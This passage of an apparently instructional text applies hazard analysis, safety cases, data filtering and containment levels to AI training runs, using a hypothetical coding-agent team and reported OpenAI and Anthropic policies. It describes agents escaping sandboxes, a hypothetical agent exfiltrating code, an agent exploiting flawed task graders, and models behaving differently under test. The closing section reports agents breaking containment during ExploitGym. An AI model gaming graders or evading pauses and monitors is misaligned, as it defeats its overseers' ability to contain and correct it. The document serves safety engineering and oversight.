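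System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance, and engineers have used it on aircraft, cars, railways and weapons. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure, which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or a program, gives commands to a system and uses feedback to judge what the system is doing. Many accidents begin when that judgement is wrong.

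### The four steps of STPA

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned would not accept, such as a break-in at a stranger's server. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as an agent with an open route to the internet. Reversing a hazard gives a rule, in this case that the agent must have no such route.
2. Draw who controls what. The diagram has an arrow for each command and another for each piece of feedback.
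3. List the unsafe control actions. For each command, the team asks what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Find the scenarios behind them. The team asks why a sensible person or a working program would do each of these things.

The answer at the fourth step may be a broken part, but Thomas (2020) also lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

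### Pausing the run

The coding-agent team begins its analysis with the command "pause the run", because most of its other safeguards are useful only if somebody can stop the agent. The loss the team wants to prevent is harm to people outside the laboratory. The hazard is an agent that keeps working after it has found a way out of its sandbox.

The engineer on night duty gives the command from a web page, and the scheduler, the program that allocates chips, carries it out. Her feedback comes from the monitor's alerts and a status line on the page. The research lead sets her deadlines, and the panel decides whether a paused run may resume.

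| How the command could be unsafe | What that would mean here |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent contacts an outside address and the run continues until morning |
| Somebody gives it wrongly | The engineer stops the training program but leaves the sandboxes running |
| It comes at the wrong time | She pauses the run an hour after the first alert |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The run restarts while the agent's route out is still open, or it stands idle for days after a harmless alert and staff become reluctant to pause again |

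The team then looks for reasons why the engineer might fail to pause, or pause too late. For example, the last nine alerts may have been false, and the research lead may have told everyone that the run must finish by Friday. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman describe similar deadline pressure in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. They report that two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives put release deadlines first.

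The wrong kind of pause can happen because the scheduler's author thought of pausing as a way to save chips. The command stops the program that updates the model but doesn't freeze the sandboxes, so anything the agent has already started keeps running. The status line shows "paused", so the engineer turns to her next alert.

The early restart comes from a cost-saving feature. The scheduler restarts any job that stops responding, and a frozen run looks just like a crashed one. Nothing has broken in either scenario, so a list of component failures would include neither.

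The team turns the scenarios into three design requirements:

- If traffic leaves a sandbox for an unlisted address, the scheduler pauses the run at once. After any other serious alert, it pauses the run unless somebody shows within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The engineer may always pause earlier without asking.
- A pause freezes the sandboxes and the scorer as well as the training program, and cuts the network. The page shows "paused" only after a separate machine has confirmed that no agent command is still running.
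- The scheduler never restarts a paused run by itself. Two named people must agree to the restart, and the research lead can't be one of them.

OpenAI adopted the same 30-minute limit in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within that time that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach them, so an agent could keep running for an hour before staff pause it. In that hour, 500 sandboxes each running a command every ten seconds would run 180,000 commands. For this reason, the coding-agent team doesn't wait for a person once traffic has left a sandbox.

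OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If the agent's attempts at tasks use half of the coding-agent project's 122,880 chip-hours, a similar system would add 12,288 chip-hours, or two more days on 256 chips.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, and it covers only what is in the diagram. If the diagram didn't include the leftover setting behind the last run's stray download, the analysis would have missed it. The diagram should also show a more capable agent as a possible source of commands. The team should ask whether the agent could send each command, starting with "resume".

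### What STPA has found in AI

By 2025 every frontier developer had published a safety framework, which sets out the AI abilities that would lead the developer to add safeguards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's code to outsiders. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same situation, which gave Mylius something to compare the results with. In one scenario, the team responsible for safeguards detects an attempt to send out code. Instead of giving the shutdown command, it lets the agent finish an urgent job under closer watch, because security staff lack the authority to overrule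 research managers. In another, a program issues a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug makes the wipe fail and nothing checks whether it worked.

Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and that the existing sketch would be stronger if it addressed those causes. This conclusion is fair but modest. The sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same time on the problem using a different method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The analysis also began after deployment, so it did not cover training.

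*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to AI systems in general, allowing for their opacity and uncertain capabilities, and found sources of harm in both development and operation. Neither study followed a company to see whether its accidents declined. The closest evidence comes from a Google pilot, described by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although this is Google's own judgement in hindsight. The effort was small, equal to five months of one person's work if "part-time" means half-time.

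The analysis might take people less work if language models did some of it, as Mylius suggests, but a team should not have an agent analyse its own containment.

### What a safety case contains

STPA helps a team find out what could go wrong. The team can then make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to aircraft, cars, hospitals and tall buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

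The coding-agent team writes a short one for the run with the stronger base model.

| Part | The coding-agent team's version |
|---|---|
| Claim: what the panel should believe | During this run, the agent is very unlikely to affect any computer outside the laboratory |
| Context: where the claim applies | The stronger base model, the same 1,000 tasks without demonstrations of attacks, and 256 chips for 20 days. Internal use and release need their own arguments |
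| Argument: why the evidence supports the claim | The agent has no route out, and if it finds one, the automatic pause will stop it before it does serious harm |
| Evidence: what the team has observed | An engineer from another team checked the network settings. The stronger model failed in 200 attempts to leave a copy of the sandbox. The pause worked in 20 unannounced drills |
| Doubts: what would defeat the argument | The agent may get better at escaping as it trains. It may behave differently in a test. A single fault may disable both the sandbox and the pause |

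Twenty successful drills don't rule out an unreliable pause, because one that fails one time in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The safety case should report that figure along with the drill results.

The doubts are the most useful part, because the team must respond to each one by doing more work or admitting that the risk remains. The team can repeat the escape test every five days with the latest version of the agent to find out whether it is getting better at escaping, and stop the run if the agent succeeds. Holding some drills during the run would partly address the possibility that the agent behaves differently in tests.

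A fault shared by two safeguards can make a run riskier than their separate failure rates suggest. If the sandbox fails in one run in 100 and the pause fails one time in ten, both fail in only one run in 1,000, provided the failures are independent. But suppose that one gateway both blocks outside traffic and reports it to the monitor. A fault there would both open the route and stop the alert. If this happens in one run in 500, about three runs in 1,000 go wrong, three times the original estimate. The team therefore moves the reporting to a separate machine.

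### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, on 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly got past their restrictions. The guidelines say that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier RL run continues. They call full safety cases "an aspirational north star", explaining that new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aircraft or nuclear power.

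The documentation has to cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of OpenAI's measures. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for ways to score well by cheating, and the team tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested. Red teams attack the sandboxes using versions of the model taken from the run. The company keeps unalterable records of what agents did. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically.

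The rules about people are at least as important, and Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes them in the most detail. A colleague writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If anyone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

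IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. If such a model has generated data or scores for another model, stopping its own run doesn't remove its influence on that model.

The guidelines covered only RL, so a model could meet them and still be used internally or sold without a safety case. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn them into fixed practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called them a good aspirational list but wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that the power wasn't concentrated at one level of management. That would help, since senior executives all share the company's interest in finishing the run.

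Seven weeks later, OpenAI closed part of the gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. However, it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says outside assessors will examine some related claims.

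It also isn't settled who would force a company to produce a convincing safety case. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability limit. The proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

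### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

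The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to prepare, and was finished 18 months before the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it "missed the key dangers" (quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*). Those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the case became a "tick-box" exercise, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

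In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called this "paper safety". He complained that safety cases were too long and bureaucratic, used obscure language, were routinely outsourced and had too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and that audits checked only the process. His review had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases".

An AI laboratory can make the same mistake in much less than 30 years. The coding-agent team's previous run had only one stray download, so the team could easily start by assuming that its sandboxes will contain a stronger agent too.

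Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Lord Cullen, a judge who led inquiries into several British disasters, said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. This is a good answer to anyone who would abolish safety cases because of the Nimrod, but it doesn't show that good ones prevent accidents. Sujan et al. (2016) report that several industries accept safety cases as a way to demonstrate disciplined risk management, but also cite studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators. The Nimrod's case may have been worse than none, because it used up money and reassured people who should have been worried.

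### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most of the AI safety cases the York researchers reviewed concentrate on deployment, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests have found nothing bad enough to prevent its release. The researchers point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument for their safety.

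They also found errors in the reasoning. In one published example, the developer cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A model may fail a set of hacking tests because it can't hack or because the tests were too short, and without an argument a reviewer can't tell which explanation the developer has ruled out. They object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another.

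The critique of timing is convincing, but it does not rule out safety cases altogether. *Safety cases for frontier AI* already mentioned development as well as deployment, and OpenAI's guidelines place the argument before and during training. The objection to separate cases is harder to answer, because OpenAI's reviews still take place stage by stage. One running document could link them, so that a doubt left over from training is still on record when somebody proposes internal use.

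AI developers have some excuse for relying on tests, since they can't tell from a training plan what a model will be able to do. That uncertainty also makes early decisions about sandboxes and tasks more important, because they have to protect people even if predictions about the model's abilities are wrong.

Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They are probably right about how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will do under pressure, and the Nimrod example supports this concern.

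### Telling a real case from a ritual one

A reviewer can look for signs that a case has affected the work:

- The team can name something it changed because of the case. If the design was the same before and after, the team probably wrote the case to defend it.
- The worst dangers come first, in language that the night engineer understands. She can say without looking it up what the case requires her to do after an alert.
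- The people who built and run the sandboxes helped to write it. A consultant who has never watched a run will describe the system in the diagram, which may not be the one in the data centre.
- Each important claim comes with a result that would make the team withdraw it. The reviewer can pick one piece of evidence at random and ask the team to produce it again that afternoon.
- The dissent report contains an objection that cost the team time. A report that asks only for clearer wording is a bad sign.
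- At least one case in the company's history has delayed or stopped a run.

The last sign depends more on managers than on documents. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

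The coding-agent team's case is fairly strong. It led to a new kind of pause and a separate machine for reporting traffic, and the night engineer knows what to do. But the colleague who writes the dissent report notices that every argument in the case is about containing the agent or stopping it if it escapes. None is about the agent's knowledge or goals. The stronger base model may have learned working attacks from its pretraining data, and some of the 900 ordinary tasks may reward cheating. The panel approves five days of training and asks the team to examine the data and the tasks before requesting more.

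## Removing hazards through data and training

The coding-agent team may be able to remove a danger, instead of guarding against it, by examining its data and tasks. Chemical engineers call this inherently safer design. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, began arguing for it after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Kletz, who wrote that "what you don't have, can't leak," asked why the works held so much hot, flammable liquid, rather than the more obvious question of how to keep it inside the pipes.

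The Bhopal disaster in India ten years later supported his argument. A pesticide factory there stored tens of tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical that it made in one step and used in the next. The factory had several safeguards, but staff had switched off the refrigeration, and the flare tower for burning escaping gas was out of service. When the chemical leaked, thousands of people died. If the factory had used the chemical as fast as it made it, little could have leaked.

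Kletz recommended using less of a dangerous material, substituting a safer one, moderating the conditions (for example, by diluting or cooling the material) and simplifying the plant so people have fewer chances to make mistakes. These changes can move a hazard elsewhere. A factory that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries by road.

Biologists applied a similar idea to living things. After the Asilomar conference, Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama developed a strain of *E. coli* that could not make a substance it needed for its cell wall and would seldom find outside a laboratory. An early version survived anyway by producing a slimy coating, so Curtiss removed that ability too. NIH wanted no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The finished strain met this standard but grew slowly and was awkward to use, and many biologists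 returned to sturdier strains when the rules allowed.

A weakened strain of a pathogen stays weak even if someone drops the flask. Similarly, a thief who copies a model's weights can't extract a dangerous fact that the model never learned.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing documents about it before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter had three parts:

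1. **Blocklist.** A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. A simple program then searched the training data and passed any document that contained fewer than two of the terms. Over 91 per cent passed.
2. **Classifier.** A harmless virology textbook uses many of the same words as a guide to weapons. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, therefore read the remaining documents and scored each for how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
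3. **Threshold.** The filter removed documents that scored above a chosen limit.

A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous documents but also removes more of the harmless ones. The strictest version, which used only the blocklist, removed about 8 per cent of the documents. Adding the classifier roughly halved the number removed in the last stage of pretraining, where O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches.

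The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtering the training data added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed. On a version of the biology test that didn't let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

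The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing biology. After 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them quickly stopped working even when the researchers continued training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

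That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more, but they think attackers would have more trouble collecting good text. The dataset and tests used in the study had cost other researchers over $200,000 to prepare, even though the material was fairly harmless.

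Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information. Given a scientific abstract with the answer in it, filtered models could use it almost as well as unfiltered ones. An agent with a search tool could find such an abstract by itself. Circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked models from using the abstract and worked better with filtering than alone. No combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a prompt containing the missing information.

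### Whether filtering works on larger models

Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in other abilities, although stricter filtering damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology first.

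The result is encouraging but small, because the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose and the filtered one kept two thirds of it. The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. One classifier was the best at recognising artificial examples of harmful text, but using it to double-check documents flagged by another classifier slightly raised the trained model's score on the test of harmful knowledge, possibly because real web pages differed too much from the artificial examples. Developers therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

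Filtering training data is difficult partly because a useful document can contain a dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of the text. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

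Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured this by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one on medical text. At the largest size, it would need about a thirtieth of the computing used for the filtered model if the filter had removed documents, and less than a seven-thousandth if it had removed tokens.

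A developer can go further and train the model to do badly on the documents removed from its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) paused pretraining every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, a model that was only filtered needed 0.1 million tokens, while one that was both filtered and adjusted this way needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. A standard method of removing knowledge after pretraining raised the requirement to only about 0.15 million.

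Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of that model's pretraining text, so the protection still took little training to undo. In smaller models, starting the treatment partway through pretraining gave clearly more resistance than starting at the beginning. At 521 million parameters, however, starting at the beginning gave about 85 per cent of the resistance of a late start and did less damage to other knowledge. The best time for an early measure may therefore depend on model size.

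These 2026 language models were all smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were themselves smaller than leading commercial models. Companies could settle the question but publish little. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

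Secrecy about filtering is a concern because a filter can remove any subject its owner dislikes. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and that someone who manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. These risks are a reason to publish the categories a filter removes and let outsiders test the model for gaps in other subjects, but they aren't a good reason to leave weapons information in the data.

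### Evo 2 and access to pathogen data

Evo 2, a model released in 2025, was trained on genomes from across all of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and generate new DNA sequences. Its makers published the weights, so they could not rely on monitoring users. Their training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 consequently did poorly at predicting which changes human viruses could tolerate.

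The makers of ESM3, a model of proteins, took a similar precaution in the version they released openly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Most of the loss in viral predictions was in a single family of viruses, so filtering gave less protection for other families than the average suggests. Further training restored almost all of the lost performance at modest cost, so leaving data out does not by itself make it safe to publish a model's weights.

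If retraining needs data that are hard to get, controlling access to those data makes a filter more useful. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what the data could help a model learn.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered use, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
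| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Users prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance and the strictest controls |

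The secure environments for the top two levels would work like some existing medical databases, where researchers send their code to the data and staff check the results before releasing them. At the highest levels, a researcher might not be allowed to take away the weights of a model trained there.

The levels follow an argument some of the same researchers had made about testing. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, recommends judging a model by what it can do instead of by a list of pathogens, because lists miss new threats. But a person deciding whether to release a dataset needs clearer instructions, so Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong in each level. Its rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government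 grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal, and the board would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak.

The proposal covers only new data, so sequences already public would remain public. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to gain the most dangerous abilities. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels would need revision if this became common. The secure environments would also be expensive, since training a model inside one requires a lot of computing. These are good reasons to start with the two highest levels, which would inconvenience the fewest researchers.

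### Teaching intended behaviour earlier

Developers also want to remove bad behaviour, such as deception or cheating. Training a model to behave as its developers intend is called alignment, and developers have usually done most of it after pretraining.

Filtering seems less suitable for removing harmful tendencies than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to two other teams that removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A model may also need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should refuse. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits Rathi and Radford's finding that models without medical knowledge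 were easier to train to refuse medical questions than unfiltered models.

A developer can instead keep the bad examples and label them. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of passages during pretraining, then prompted the finished model with the "good" marker. The method reduced unwanted output, such as insults and personal information, up to tenfold. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction at the end, which is direct evidence for starting early. But the models were very small by current standards, and avoiding insults is much easier to define than staying within instructions.

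A more recent experiment dealt with behaviour closer to the present danger. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues added artificial documents about AI systems behaving well to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of test questions, compared with 45 per cent without the extra documents. Later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. However, the questions described invented situations, and answering them correctly is very different from behaving well during a week of unsupervised work.

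Chen and colleagues suggest a related filter that would remove research papers describing how an AI could cheat or sabotage its developers, but they did not test it. Such a filter might also make a model less useful for safety research, so a developer would need to measure that loss as well as any safety benefit.

The case for starting early is simpler in RL, because if cheating scores well, training strengthens it from the first day. One possible remedy is gradient routing, which directs what the model learns from suspect examples into a separate part of the model that the developer later deletes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied it to models with up to 8 billion parameters. An earlier RL experiment had used a model about 30,000 times smaller, which moved around a grid of 25 squares. The method still needs some way to detect suspect behaviour,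 though the detection can miss some cases.

OpenAI decided to start alignment earlier after the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company now applies its core alignment techniques at more stages of RL training for its most capable models. It is improving the models that score behaviour so that they detect unsafe actions in more kinds of task. It also trains models to be more honest about what they have done and what they can't do, and to stop exploiting faults in scorers and tools. More of the training now covers actions that could harm outside systems.

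OpenAI used part of its two-week pause in training to strengthen this work, according to its *Path to Astra*. But it has published no figures on what the change achieved, and it introduced tighter isolation and more monitoring at about the same time. If its agents cause fewer incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell which change was responsible. Training could also teach a model to cheat in ways its scorer misses, if the model is punished only for the cheating the scorer detects.

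### What a team can remove

Filtering works best on knowledge that is specific, rare and unnecessary for the model's legitimate work. Details of how to make a pathogen more transmissible meet all three conditions for a coding model. Filtering offers less protection if users can easily find the information and paste it into a prompt.

General coding skill meets none of the three conditions. A model learns it from almost every program it reads, customers want it, and repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it. Even if a developer removed every published attack from the data, a model that programs well enough could still work out new ones. Filtering might delay this or make the model worse at using known attacks, but it isn't a reliable way to produce a model that programs well and can't break into computers.

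The coding-agent team can still use Kletz's principles to make its own tasks less dangerous.

| Principle | In a chemical plant | In the coding-agent project |
|---|---|---|
| Use less | Store less of a poisonous chemical | Drop security tasks that teach the agent nothing new |
| Substitute | Use a less poisonous ingredient | Give the agent crash reports instead of asking it to demonstrate attacks |
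| Moderate | Dilute the chemical or keep it cooler | Put the flaws in small invented programs that nobody uses |
| Simplify | Remove unnecessary pipes and valves | Install common packages in advance and take away the package tool where a task doesn't need it |

The panel has already required the crash reports. The team adopts the other three changes for the security tasks, which leaves 70 of them.

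The pretraining data are harder to change. The team finds thousands of articles in them that explain attacks, but removing these would mean paying for pretraining again, and many also explain how to fix the vulnerabilities. The team records in its safety case that the agent probably knows these attacks, and asks the staff preparing the next base model to test a filter that removes only complete malicious programs.

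The 900 ordinary tasks are easier to fix. Two engineers spend three days trying to get full marks without doing the work, and find that 36 tasks accept a program that prints the expected answers. They repair 30 and discard six. Logs from the first five days of training show that the agent had already found this trick on 11 of the 36.

The research lead suggests continuing with the repaired tasks, since the trick no longer earns points. The panel disagrees, because the agent may have learned a more general habit of looking for shortcuts. The team goes back to the version saved before training began and discards five days of training on 256 chips, or 30,720 chip-hours, a quarter of the project's budget. One engineer could have prevented the loss with six days of work before the run.

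## Containing experiments

The coding-agent team has made its tasks less dangerous, but the stronger base model still contains knowledge of thousands of published attacks, and nobody knows how well it could use them. Before restarting the run, the team has to decide how tightly to confine the agent. Biologists make the same decision before they work with a microbe, usually by choosing one of four standard containment levels.

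### The four biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH published their guide to biosafety levels (BSL) in 1984, and many other countries use similar levels. Each level combines working habits, equipment and features of the building, and adds to the level below it.

| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Strains not known to make healthy adults ill, such as laboratory *E. coli* | Hand-washing, protective clothing, an ordinary bench |
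| BSL-2 | Causes of moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, and enclosed cabinets for work that may splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all work with the microbe, two sets of doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal microbes, usually without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | An isolated building or zone, air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out, treatment of all air and waste |

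The researchers and their biosafety committee choose the level by assessing how ill the microbe makes people, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. They also consider the procedure, because the same microbe is more dangerous in large amounts. Under the American guidance, a laboratory can test patients' blood for HIV at BSL-2 but should use BSL-3 practices to grow the virus in bulk.

Biologists choose the containment level before work starts because much of the protection is built into the lab, and nobody can add inward airflow to a room halfway through an experiment. An infected worker may also pass on a disease before feeling ill, so precautions that begin only when someone has symptoms may come too late.

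When biologists don't know how dangerous a microbe is, they start with a high level of containment. Biosafety guidance tells them to treat a close relative of a BSL-4 microbe as BSL-4 until they have enough evidence to move it to a lower level.

Containment protects people only from what stays inside. In 2014, CDC staff prepared anthrax bacteria in a BSL-3 laboratory and, believing the bacteria were dead, sent them to laboratories with less protection. The mistake may have exposed dozens of people, although none fell ill. It happened because staff relied on an untested assumption about the material they sent out, not because the doors or airflow failed.

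### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic borrowed the idea in September 2023 for its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including the leading models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later, and promised to pause training if it could not put the safeguards a model required in place.

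The main difference from biology is timing. A microbiologist usually knows what tuberculosis does before working with it, but a developer has to train a model to find out what it can do. Anthropic tried to address this by testing models during training, each time effective compute had grown fourfold and at least every three months. But a model might acquire an ability between tests that called for a higher safety level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar weakness, because it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for a dangerous ability.

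Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes followed the biologists' rule of starting with strict containment when the risk is uncertain. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter controls for Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

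The ASL-3 safeguards dealt mainly with misuse by customers and theft of the weights, which the next section covers. They dealt less with what an agent could reach during training.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now relies on published plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the company's models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that one company's pause achieves little if less careful companies carry on. That may be true, but the change removes the condition that made the levels resemble biological containment, where a laboratory without a BSL-3 room may not grow tuberculosis even if a rival is about to.

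### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got through their containment during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to use the internet or communicate with agents on other tasks.

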